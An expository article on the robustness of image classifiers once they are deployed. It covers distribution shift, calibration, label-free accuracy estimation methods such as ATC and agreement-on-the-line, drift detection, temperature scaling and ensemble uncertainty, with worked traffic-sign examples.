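# Robustness of image classifiers at inference: explanation, uncertainty and intervention

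## What robustness means once a classifier is in use

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "horse" for a photograph, or "stop" or "yield" for a road sign. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the labels people gave to a large set of example images. Robustness is how well the classifier maintains its performance on images that differ from those examples. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites an international standard that extends the definition to "any circumstances". No classifier comes close to that, so researchers test the circumstances they care about.

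AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2024) argue that robustness research concentrates on data collection and optimisation and neglects inference, the stage at which a trained model runs on new images. They make this claim on a slide and don't support it with a count of papers. Inference still merits separate treatment, because once a model is in use in a car or a clinic, its weights usually stay fixed and the people who operate it have to decide what to do with each prediction as it arrives.

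### How an image becomes a label

Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, assembled pictures of fourteen types of traffic sign, among them stop, yield, no entry and the warning for a hump in the road. Take a classifier for these fourteen. The image enters as a grid of pixel values, and layer after layer transforms the grid into other numbers. The vector that enters the last layer holds the penultimate features, often hundreds or thousands of numbers that reflect whatever helped to separate the classes in training: a red border, say, or the slant of a stroke. From this vector $h$ the last layer computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum plus a constant: $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

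$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the model's confidence.

Suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 4 for stop, 2 for yield and 1 for no entry. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the label is "stop" with a confidence of 0.844. Suppose a second picture looks much less like any sign, and every logit is 3 lower, at 1, −1 and −2. The probabilities are the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. It discards their overall level, which is one possible clue that the picture matches none of the classes.

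A traffic-sign classifier of this kind will label even a photograph of a cow as a sign. Its probabilities cover only the listed classes and must add up to one, so with fourteen classes the largest can never fall below 1/14, about 7%. In *Inferential Machine Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2025) describe such systems as "doomed to choose" because they have no mechanism for establishing whether an image holds enough information for an answer.

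Inference takes place in two settings. In testing, developers run the model on many images whose labels they know and count the errors. In deployment nobody has the labels, and the model often receives just one image at a time, which rules out many diagnostic tools. For example, Prabhushankar and AlRegib point out that developers can judge how well a model suits a type of image from the spread of its features over a whole dataset, but not from a single image, which has no spread. The error rate from testing is also a guide to deployment only if the deployment images resemble the test images.

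### What changes between the test and the road

The images a classifier receives in use often differ from those it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift, and an image unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. Distribution shift covers several problems that have little in common.

Corruption is the one that researchers can most easily produce to order. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied fifteen kinds of damage to them, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression artefacts. Each comes in five severities. The result, ImageNet-C, became the usual yardstick. Since fog hides more than a change of brightness does, they divide a model's errors on each corruption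 $c$, summed over the severities $s$, by those of AlexNet, an older network:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

ResNet-50, a widely used network, lost much of its advantage over the older AlexNet when images were corrupted. It got 23.9% of the clean images wrong, against AlexNet's 43.5%, so its clean error was 55% of AlexNet's. Across the fifteen corruptions, that ratio averaged 76.7%.

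Some kinds of image degradation can reduce accuracy much more than others. Temel and colleagues trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clean images of traffic signs and tested them on 200,040 degraded ones. Darkening lowered accuracy by a few percent at most, because preprocessing had already evened out the images' brightness. Video encoding errors, which displace parts of the picture, cut every classifier's accuracy by at least 30% even at the mildest level. The classifiers were small even for 2017, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for current models. The pattern still makes sense, because the worst conditions were those that destroyed or misplaced the shapes on the sign.

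ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) notes. It is also a weaker test for newer models trained on pictures scraped from the web. These models have already seen many blurred and badly compressed pictures, so a good score may show only familiarity. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with pasted image patches. In a task with sixteen broad classes, one large model correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted images, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images covered with patches.

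Natural shift comes from real differences between images rather than from an applied filter. A yield sign in another country may differ in colour, lettering or proportions, and a new camera or an unfamiliar season also changes the picture. The correct label is still one of the classifier's options, even though the sign looks different. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, using over a million sign images they collected from around the world. For each regional test set, they removed from training both that dataset and every other image from the same region, because a model could otherwise pass the test by learning the region's signs from other datasets.

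When an image belongs to a new class, the classifier has no correct label for it. Suppose the fourteen-sign classifier is in a car that passes a red-edged triangle with a leaping deer, a sign for which it has no output. The nearest match is probably the hump warning, also a triangle, and the classifier may well return "hump" with high confidence. Such gaps are not unusual. The collection by Zhao and colleagues distinguishes 454 categories, while a widely used German benchmark has 43, so a model trained on the German set has no output for at least 411 of the 454. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the corresponding task, open-set recognition, as classifying the known classes while identifying the unknown ones. Developers can add an "other" class and fill it with examples, but they cannot include signs they did not anticipate,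 such as the deer sign.

Adversarial examples, finally, are images that somebody has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets them wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast with corruption in two formulas. For a classifier $f$ and a set of corruptions $C$, corruption robustness is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all alterations $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$:

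$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

A classifier can perform well on average under random noise but very badly in the worst case, because random noise almost never produces the pattern that an attacker computes from the network itself.

### What training can and cannot cover

The two main ways to make a classifier more robust during training are augmentation and adversarial training. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as cropped, blurred or recoloured versions, and keeps their original labels so that the model learns to ignore the changes. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the current model's loss, then trains the model on the changed image with its true label.

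Both work, within limits. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their large model on the distortions they had invented, and accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the pasted patches. They did this to show that the distorted images still held enough information to be classified. They were not recommending the method, since a test is no longer useful once a model has trained on it. But the experiment also shows that augmentation requires someone to list the distortion beforehand. Hendrycks and Dietterich report earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not help with other types.

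A poor choice of added training images can do harm. When Temel and colleagues added mirrored copies of the signs, accuracy fell by 6.78%, probably because mirroring makes a "no left" sign look like a "no right" sign. Adding degraded versions of signs already in the training set made almost no difference. Adding degraded signs from a simulator helped in 72 of 84 combinations of classifier and condition. Most classifiers improved even on haze, which the added images did not include, so the benefit can extend to conditions that resemble the added ones. Adversarial training is limited in a similar way, because the trainer must fix the type and size of alteration in advance and an attacker can use others.

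Prabhushankar and AlRegib add an argument about timing. Unusual images may not exist yet at training time. If they do, using them early disrupts the stage when the model should learn from ordinary cases, and a later stage devoted to them tends to make the model forget the ordinary ones. This seems the weaker half of their case because techniques exist to reduce forgetting, though the two say these lower overall performance at large scale. Training on huge collections has also clearly widened the range of images classifiers can handle. On the six new distortions, the best models that Li and colleagues tested matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. But no amount of training can add the deer sign to a list of fourteen labels that lacks it, or show that a particular picture is one of the remaining failures.

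### Three demands, and one overloaded word

*Robustness at Inference*, a tutorial that the two Georgia Tech engineers gave at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2024, starts from the view that invariance to noise is too narrow a measure of robustness. A classifier that labels the deer sign "hump" in sunshine, rain and fog is perfectly invariant but wrong every time. The tutorial instead sets three requirements: a network must give people relevant explanations of its decisions, indicate when and about what it lacks knowledge, and let people intervene at the moment of decision. For the deer sign, an explanation might reveal that the label rested on the red triangle alone, an uncertainty score might flag the picture, and a person or a safety rule might then set the label aside. Because these are requirements rather than findings, experiments are needed to establish whether each method's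 heatmaps or scores expose such errors.

The third demand goes by the name of intervenability, which the two define as the amenability of a network's decisions to human interventions. They then use the word in several senses. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023), in *Robust Neural Networks*, list five:

- In the causal sense, an intervention is a manipulation that tests what a decision depends on. Paint out the deer and see whether the label changes.
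- The privacy sense comes from data protection, where intervenability means that the people concerned can interfere with the processing of data, for instance by having it stopped.
- In the interpretability sense, an explanation stops being a justification after the fact and takes part in the decision.
- Prompting means steering a model with instructions, such as clicks on the object of interest.
- Benchmarking counts as intervention because it changes images systematically to test the model. ImageNet-C is an intervention in this sense.

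An intervention is not guaranteed to help. Prabhushankar and AlRegib cite a study with about 200,000 prompts on 6,000 images, in which people clicked on objects to help a model outline them. The participants tended to click too often and to adopt strategies that made the outlines worse. None of the five senses has a numerical measure, although a formal measure exists for models whose intermediate judgements people can correct.

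The list combines two activities that should be kept separate. Assessing a prediction produces information about it, such as a confidence, a heatmap or the result of painting out the deer, but doesn't change the label. When a system acts on a prediction, it withholds the label, offers several, passes the image to a person or corrects the answer. A good assessment is of little use if nobody acts on it, and the right action also depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which no assessment includes. For example, braking for a hump that isn't there does less harm than missing a stop sign.

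### Ten predictions and four measures

An invented example shows how to measure the quality of an assessment. A classifier labels ten images, listed from highest to lowest confidence. The last two columns show the results if the system answers only for the image in that row and those above it.

| Image | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0/1 |
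| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0/2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.90 | right | 40% | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.85 | right | 50% | 1/5 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 1/6 |
| 7 | 0.70 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 |
| 8 | 0.60 | right | 80% | 2/8 |
| 9 | 0.55 | wrong | 90% | 3/9 |
| 10 | 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 4/10 |

Accuracy is the share of right predictions, here 60%. It describes the classifier as a whole and does not help with any single image.

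Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its predictions that are right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with a confidence near 0.80 are right. The ten confidences average 77.1%, but only 60% of the predictions are right, so this classifier is overconfident by 17.1 percentage points. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of its day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters of older designs), and that their calibration suffered less under distribution shift. Overconfidence therefore has to be measured for each model.

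AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Six right and four wrong predictions form 24 right-wrong pairs. The wrong prediction at 0.95 ranks below only two of the right ones, the one at 0.70 ranks below five, and those at 0.55 and 0.40 rank below all six. So 2 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 19 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. AUROC can also measure how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, with those two groups replacing right and wrong predictions.

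Ranking and calibration are separate properties of a classifier's confidences. Subtracting 0.171 from all ten confidences makes their average equal the accuracy but doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays at 19/24. A classifier that reported 0.60 for every image would also match its accuracy on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidences would be useless for deciding which labels to trust.

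Coverage and selective error measure the effect of using the confidence score to decide which images the model answers. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective error is its error rate on those. If the system answers only at a confidence of 0.80 or more, coverage is 60% and selective error is 1/6, about 17%, down from 40% when it answers everything. The rule also withholds the answer for image 8, which was correct. The overall result depends on what happens to the four images the system doesn't answer. If a person labels them all correctly, nine of the ten final labels are right; if nobody looks at them, the car passes four signs with no label for them. The remaining error is image 3. To withhold that answer too, the operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.95, and the system would then answer only two of the ten images.

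## Estimating accuracy on new images without labels

Operators rarely have labels after deployment, but they often have plenty of unlabelled images, such as a week of road sign photos from a new country or a month of scans from a new hospital. Several methods estimate a classifier's overall accuracy on such a batch. None of them reliably identifies individual mistakes, but an operator can use the estimate to decide whether to run the classifier in that setting.

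All the methods start with the trained classifier, the new batch, and a validation set of labelled images that resemble the training data but were not used in training.

### Three estimates from the confidences

The simplest estimate is average confidence, the mean of the model's confidences over the new batch. For a perfectly calibrated model, this mean would equal the accuracy. On the ten images of the previous section, which serve here as the validation set, the model's average confidence was 77.1% but its accuracy was only 60%. If a new batch of ten unlabeled images has confidences of 0.96, 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.51, 0.45 and 0.39, the estimated accuracy is 68%. This is probably too high, since the model was overconfident on the validation set.

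Difference of confidences, a method from Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, corrects for this. The operator measures how far the average confidence $\bar c$ has fallen and subtracts the fall from the validation accuracy $A$:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{val}} - (\bar{c}_{\text{val}} - \bar{c}_{\text{new}})$$

In this example, the estimate is 60 − (77.1 − 68) = 50.9%. It is correct only if the model is exactly as overconfident on the new images as on the old ones. A second version replaces the one-for-one subtraction with a line that predicts the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence. To fit the line, the operator corrupts labelled images in various ways and records how much each corruption lowers confidence and accuracy.

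Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy by counting the images whose confidence exceeds a threshold, instead of averaging confidences. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose the threshold so that the share of validation images above it equals the validation accuracy. The estimated accuracy on a new batch is the share of its images above the same threshold. In the ten-image example, accuracy is 60%, so six confidences must lie above the threshold, and any value between 0.70 and 0.80 works. With a threshold of 0.75, only four images in the new batch exceed it, so the estimate is 40%.

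One of the six validation images above 0.75, image 3, is classified wrongly, but image 8, below the threshold, is classified correctly, so the count still matches the accuracy. The share above the threshold equals the accuracy exactly when a batch has as many wrong predictions above it as right ones below it, and ATC works only as long as these numbers stay equal after the shift. The three methods estimate the accuracy of the same ten predictions at 68%, 50.9% and 40%, and without labels there is no way to tell which is closest.

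### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose the car then drives through a forest, and its next ten signs happen to produce the same ten confidences as the validation set. Eight are the unlisted deer warning, which the classifier labels "hump", and two are stop signs, which it labels correctly. Six confidences exceed 0.75, so ATC estimates the accuracy at 60%, while the true accuracy is 20%. Difference of confidences also gives 60%, and average confidence gives 77.1%.

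Researchers usually exclude new classes from the problem. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for instance, defines the task for an unchanged list of classes. But models can be confidently wrong about familiar classes too. Guillory and colleagues tested their methods on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers chose because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them. Average confidence differed from the true accuracy by a mean of 47.6 percentage points, and the fitted version of difference of confidences by 38.9.

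Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the old labelled data and the new unlabelled images determine accuracy on the new images only if some assumption about the shift also fixes $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image. Without such an assumption, the same images could have different correct labels, and the classifier could have a different accuracy even though its outputs were the same. Any method that uses only the images and outputs would give the same estimate in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

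They illustrate this with two standard assumptions. An invented example shows how the two can conflict. A classifier distinguishes distant signs only as mostly red or mostly white, and labels the red ones "stop" and the white ones "yield". The validation set has 50 stop signs, 45 of which look red, and 50 yield signs, 15 of which look red. The classifier therefore labels 45 stop signs and 35 yield signs correctly, or 80 of the 100. In a new batch of 100 signs, 84 look red and 16 look white.

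The change could be covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the label probabilities for a given image do not. In the validation set, 75% of red-looking signs were stop signs and 87.5% of white-looking signs were yield signs. If those rates still hold, the classifier gets 63 + 14 = 77 of the 100 images right. The change could also be label shift, in which the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. A batch of 90 stop signs and 10 yield signs would also produce 81 + 3 = 84 red-looking images, but the classifier would get 81 + 7 = 88 right. The images are consistent with both estimates, so the operator has to know something about the new roads to choose between 77% and 88%.

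*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes covariate shift as the common assumption in this field and says that most work relies on strong assumptions about where a change comes from. In practice, images can come from a new group of patients and a faulty scanner at the same time.

Garg and colleagues work out one case where ATC is exact. Their toy classifier relies on a valid cue and a misleading one, such as a background that usually appears with one class. All its errors and all its scores below the threshold occur on images where the misleading cue indicates the wrong class. If such images become twice as common, the errors and the low scores both double, and the estimate stays correct. But if the new batch lacks the images in which the valid cue is clearest, ATC can overestimate the accuracy.

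### Agreement between models

Agreement between different classifiers can also help estimate accuracy. The naive method trains two models on the same data with different random settings and uses the rate at which they give the same label as the estimated accuracy. It fails when both models make the same mistakes.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement between models to estimate accuracy indirectly. Earlier research had found that, for many shifts, models' accuracy on shifted images plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones falls close to a straight line. An operator could use that line to estimate a model's new accuracy from its old one, but fitting it requires labels for the shifted images. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks fall on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

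The procedure needs several models. The operator computes the agreement of each pair on the validation set and on the new batch, then fits

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) = a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{val}}) + b$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and so makes the points straighter. The operator then puts a model's validation accuracy through the same line. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with artificial fog added to the shifted copy, the fitted values were $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. A model with 95% validation accuracy has $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$. The line turns this into 1.192, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3%. The line through the true accuracies, which takes labels to draw, gives 87.4%.

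A refined version also uses how often the model in question agrees with each of the others on the new batch. Each pair of models gives one equation in their two unknown accuracies, so the method needs at least three models, which give three equations for three unknowns. Baek and colleagues also used copies of a model saved during a single training run instead of separately trained models, and the estimates were off by 2.19 points on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 and 3.61 points on a re-collected version of ImageNet.

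The method assumes that the line for agreement rates coincides with the line for accuracies, and nobody has fully explained why it should. The two lines don't coincide for several older kinds of classifier, such as random forests. But the method gives the operator a partial check that the confidence methods lack. If the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the operator has little reason to trust the estimate.

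### How large the errors are

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on the same networks. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for the DenseNet-121 network after temperature scaling, a recalibration step explained in the next section. The ATC column uses a score computed from all the class probabilities, not just the largest.

| Images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement of two models | ATC |
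|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC has the lowest error in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions. The rows with new subgroups resemble the case of a classifier that learned "dog" from some breeds and is then shown others. The correct class is one the classifier knows, so these failures are closer to ordinary use than the deer sign. For new subgroups of living things, fitting a line on labelled examples from the familiar subgroups cut the error of difference of confidences from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without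 any fitting.

Baek and colleagues compared their refined agreement method with ATC on ten shifts. On satellite images, the agreement method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.3 percentage points and ATC's by 1.5. ATC was better on the re-collected ImageNet, with an error of 1.1 against 2.1, but did worse on low-accuracy models. On two datasets, cancer tissue and wildlife cameras, the plotted points did not form a line. The agreement method was off by 5.5 percentage points on cancer tissue and ATC by 11.9. On wildlife cameras, their errors were 5.0 and 12.1, and plain average confidence did slightly better than either, at 4.5.

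An overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on rare classes, which is serious in medicine. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that a single correction for all classes leaves a model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They gave each class its own threshold or correction and tested this on 197 shifts. Seven were skin-lesion collections from other institutions, and the rest were corrupted versions of two standard photograph sets. The error of ATC fell from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and from 4.5 to 2.9 when they recalibrated first. But under extreme label shift, when a batch contained only the two rarest of ten classes, the average error across the methods fell only from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

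The largest comparison so far, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging than the early results. It tested ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as a new camera location, background or group of people. Earlier papers relied heavily on corruptions, which partly explains their good scores. They also used different measures from *ODP-Bench*, which mainly evaluates whether a method ranks accuracies in the right order. When the true accuracies are close together, a method can easily get the order wrong even if each estimate is only a few points off.

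Their pool includes networks that started from the weights of CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. On several of the natural-shift datasets, these make up a third of the models. Such networks are particularly difficult for agreement methods because copies of one pretrained model, each adapted to the same task, share most of what they have learned and tend to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar images. Their agreement then stays high while their accuracy falls. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making adapted copies of CLIP differ. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, shuffling the training data gave estimates that were off by an average of 37% of the true value, and giving each copy a different subset of the data gave an average error of 36%. Starting each copy's last layer from different random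 weights reduced the error to 15%, which is still well short of the precision that Baek and colleagues got from networks trained from scratch.

Confidence-like scores can be unreliable for CLIP. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy can hold steady or even rise on shifted images while an existing uncertainty estimator gets much worse, because the estimator treats a new artistic style as new content. The finding concerns scores for single images, but an accuracy estimate that averaged such scores would probably be too pessimistic.

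### Drift detection

An operator can also use a statistical test to check whether the new images differ from the old ones, which is called drift detection. The operator picks a quantity to compare and calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both batches came from the same distribution. If that probability falls below a preset level, commonly 5%, the monitor raises an alarm.

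The quantity compared between batches may come from the model's outputs, such as the share of images with confidence above 0.75. If that share is six of ten in one batch and four of ten in another, the gap is not evidence of a change, because chance easily produces such a gap in batches that small. With 1,000 images in each batch, a gap as large as 60% against 55% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With 100,000 in each, the test flags even 60% against 59%, though a difference of one point may not matter. A weekly test at the 5% level also raises two or three false alarms a year when nothing has changed.

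Tests on the penultimate features are similar but compare whole vectors. One method trains a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If its AUROC on held-out images is clearly above 0.5, the two batches differ. Other methods compute a distance between the two sets of feature vectors, then shuffle the images between the batches many times to see how large a distance could arise by chance.

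A detected difference between old and new images may not affect the predicted labels. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so if the features move at right angles to every class's weights, a test can detect the change even though every logit and label stays the same. Guillory and colleagues tested how well distances between old and new images predict accuracy. On artificial corruptions, the Fréchet distance did as well as difference of confidences, with an error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts, none of the distances beat average confidence, which was off by 9.2 points. Training a classifier to separate old images from new did not significantly improve on assuming that accuracy had not changed, which was off by 23 points.

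The cancer-tissue images in Camelyon17 show the same problem in medicine. The test images were prepared at a different hospital from the training images. Baek and colleagues note that networks with the same accuracy on familiar tissue differed widely in accuracy on the new tissue. A drift test on the pixels doesn't use the network, so it would give the same result for all of them. It could correctly detect that the slides had changed, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether its own model had become worse.

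Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm. The forest batch has the same confidences as the validation set, so a test on confidences detects no change. A test on the predicted labels might, because eight "hump" warnings in ten signs is unusual. It therefore makes sense to monitor more than one quantity.

After an alarm, the most dependable step is to label a random sample of the new images. If the true accuracy is near 60%, the accuracy measured on 100 labels will be within about 10 points of it 95% of the time, and with 400 labels within about 5. This requires no assumption about the shift. A person can label 100 road signs in a few minutes, but Garg and colleagues' claim that fresh labels are prohibitively expensive may well be true of skin lesions that need a biopsy.

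## Estimating the uncertainty of a single prediction

To judge the label given to the sign now in front of the car, the operator needs a score for that image, because an accuracy estimate for a week of photographs helps little with a single prediction. The score is useful if wrong predictions tend to get worse values than right ones.

### Confidence, margin and entropy

The cheapest scores come straight from the class probabilities. Besides confidence, they include the margin, which is the gap between the two largest probabilities, and entropy, which depends on all $K$ of them:

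$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if all $K$ classes have the same probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The prediction for the stop sign in the first section, with probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, has a confidence of 0.844, a margin of 0.730 and an entropy of 0.52 nats, where the maximum is 1.10.

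With two classes, the three scores always rank images in the same order, but with more classes they can rank them differently. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has the same confidence as one with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The first has the smaller margin (0.01 against 0.25) because its top two classes are almost equally likely, but the second has the higher entropy (1.04 against 0.74) because the rest of its probability is more spread out.

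In practice, confidence, entropy and the margin between the two largest logits are about equally good at catching mistakes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests these scores on 16 classifiers, made by fitting a new last layer to each of four convolutional networks on each of four datasets. The average AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones was 0.876 for confidence, 0.874 for the margin and 0.870 for entropy. The largest logit on its own, which keeps the overall level of the logits that softmax discards, averaged only 0.804.

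### Calibration error and temperature scaling

The usual measure of how far a model's confidences are from being calibrated is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues compute it by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width according to confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they take the gap between accuracy and average confidence, then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

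$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

With five bins, the top bin holds five of the ten predictions from the first section, with an average confidence of 93.2% and an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 13.2 points. The next two bins hold two predictions each, with gaps of 25 and 7.5 points, and a fourth holds one, with a gap of 40 points. The weighted average of these gaps, the ECE, is 17.1 points. It equals the overconfidence calculated earlier because the model is overconfident in every occupied bin. With ten bins, the same predictions give an ECE of 26.1 points, because the model is underconfident in some of the narrower bins and those gaps now add to the total instead of offsetting overconfidence. Ten predictions are far too few for a stable ECE, but even with thousands, two ECE values are comparable only if they use the same bins.

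Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become overconfident because, even after they classify nearly every training image correctly, they can still lower their training loss by becoming more confident. They observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its predicted probabilities became worse.

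Temperature scaling corrects the confidences afterwards without retraining the network. It divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The stop sign's logits were 4, 2 and 1. Dividing them by a temperature of $T = 2$ gives 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. The confidence drops from 84.4% to 62.9%, but the label is still "stop", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. Accuracy therefore stays the same. To choose $T$, the developer minimises the average of $-\ln p_y$ over a labelled validation set, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss is 4.6 when the correct class has a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.7 when it has a probability of 0.5.

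Fitting this single number takes a fraction of a second and works surprisingly well. ECE fell from 12.7% to 1.0% for the type of 110-layer network described above, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which computes each new logit from all the old ones, raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 20.1%. With 100 classes, it has thousands of parameters, which overfitted the small validation set.

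Temperature scaling does little to improve the ranking of images by confidence. It can change the ranking when there are more than two classes, although Kalita and Singh write that it does not. For example, an image with class probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 ranks above one with 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01, but a temperature of 2 reverses their order by changing their confidences to 0.44 and 0.48. Such reversals had almost no effect in Kalita and Singh's experiments, where the average AUROC was 0.876 both before and after scaling. The method also assumes that new images resemble the validation set. If fog makes the model more overconfident than it was on clear images, a temperature fitted on clear images is too low.

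### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Many different networks can fit the same training images. These networks should agree on a new image if the training data determine its label, but they may disagree otherwise. Two common methods use this disagreement to estimate uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates the uncertainty of a prediction using one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable dropout after training, but in this method it stays on. The operator runs the same image through the network $M$ times, with different values switched off each time, and averages the $M$ sets of probabilities. With 20 runs, each prediction takes roughly 20 times the computation, but there is only one network to train and store.

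A deep ensemble consists of $M$ separately trained networks, usually with the same design but different random starting weights. Each processes the image once, and the operator again averages the probabilities. With five members, training and prediction take about five times as much computation, and the weights take about five times as much storage. A variant that needs less of both shares every layer except the last and trains several versions of that last layer. In Kalita and Singh's tests, using five last layers barely helped. The averaged confidence had an AUROC of 0.854, against 0.851 for a single last layer.

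Both methods give several sets of probabilities $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ with an average $\bar p$. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{mean entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The second part, called mutual information, is whatever remains after subtracting the mean entropy from the total. Two cases with two members and two classes show the difference, with all entropies in nats:

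| First member | Second member | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so its confidence, margin and entropy cannot distinguish them. Each member is undecided in the first case, while in the second each is nearly certain of a different class. The disagreement in the second case is about 0.64 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two members.

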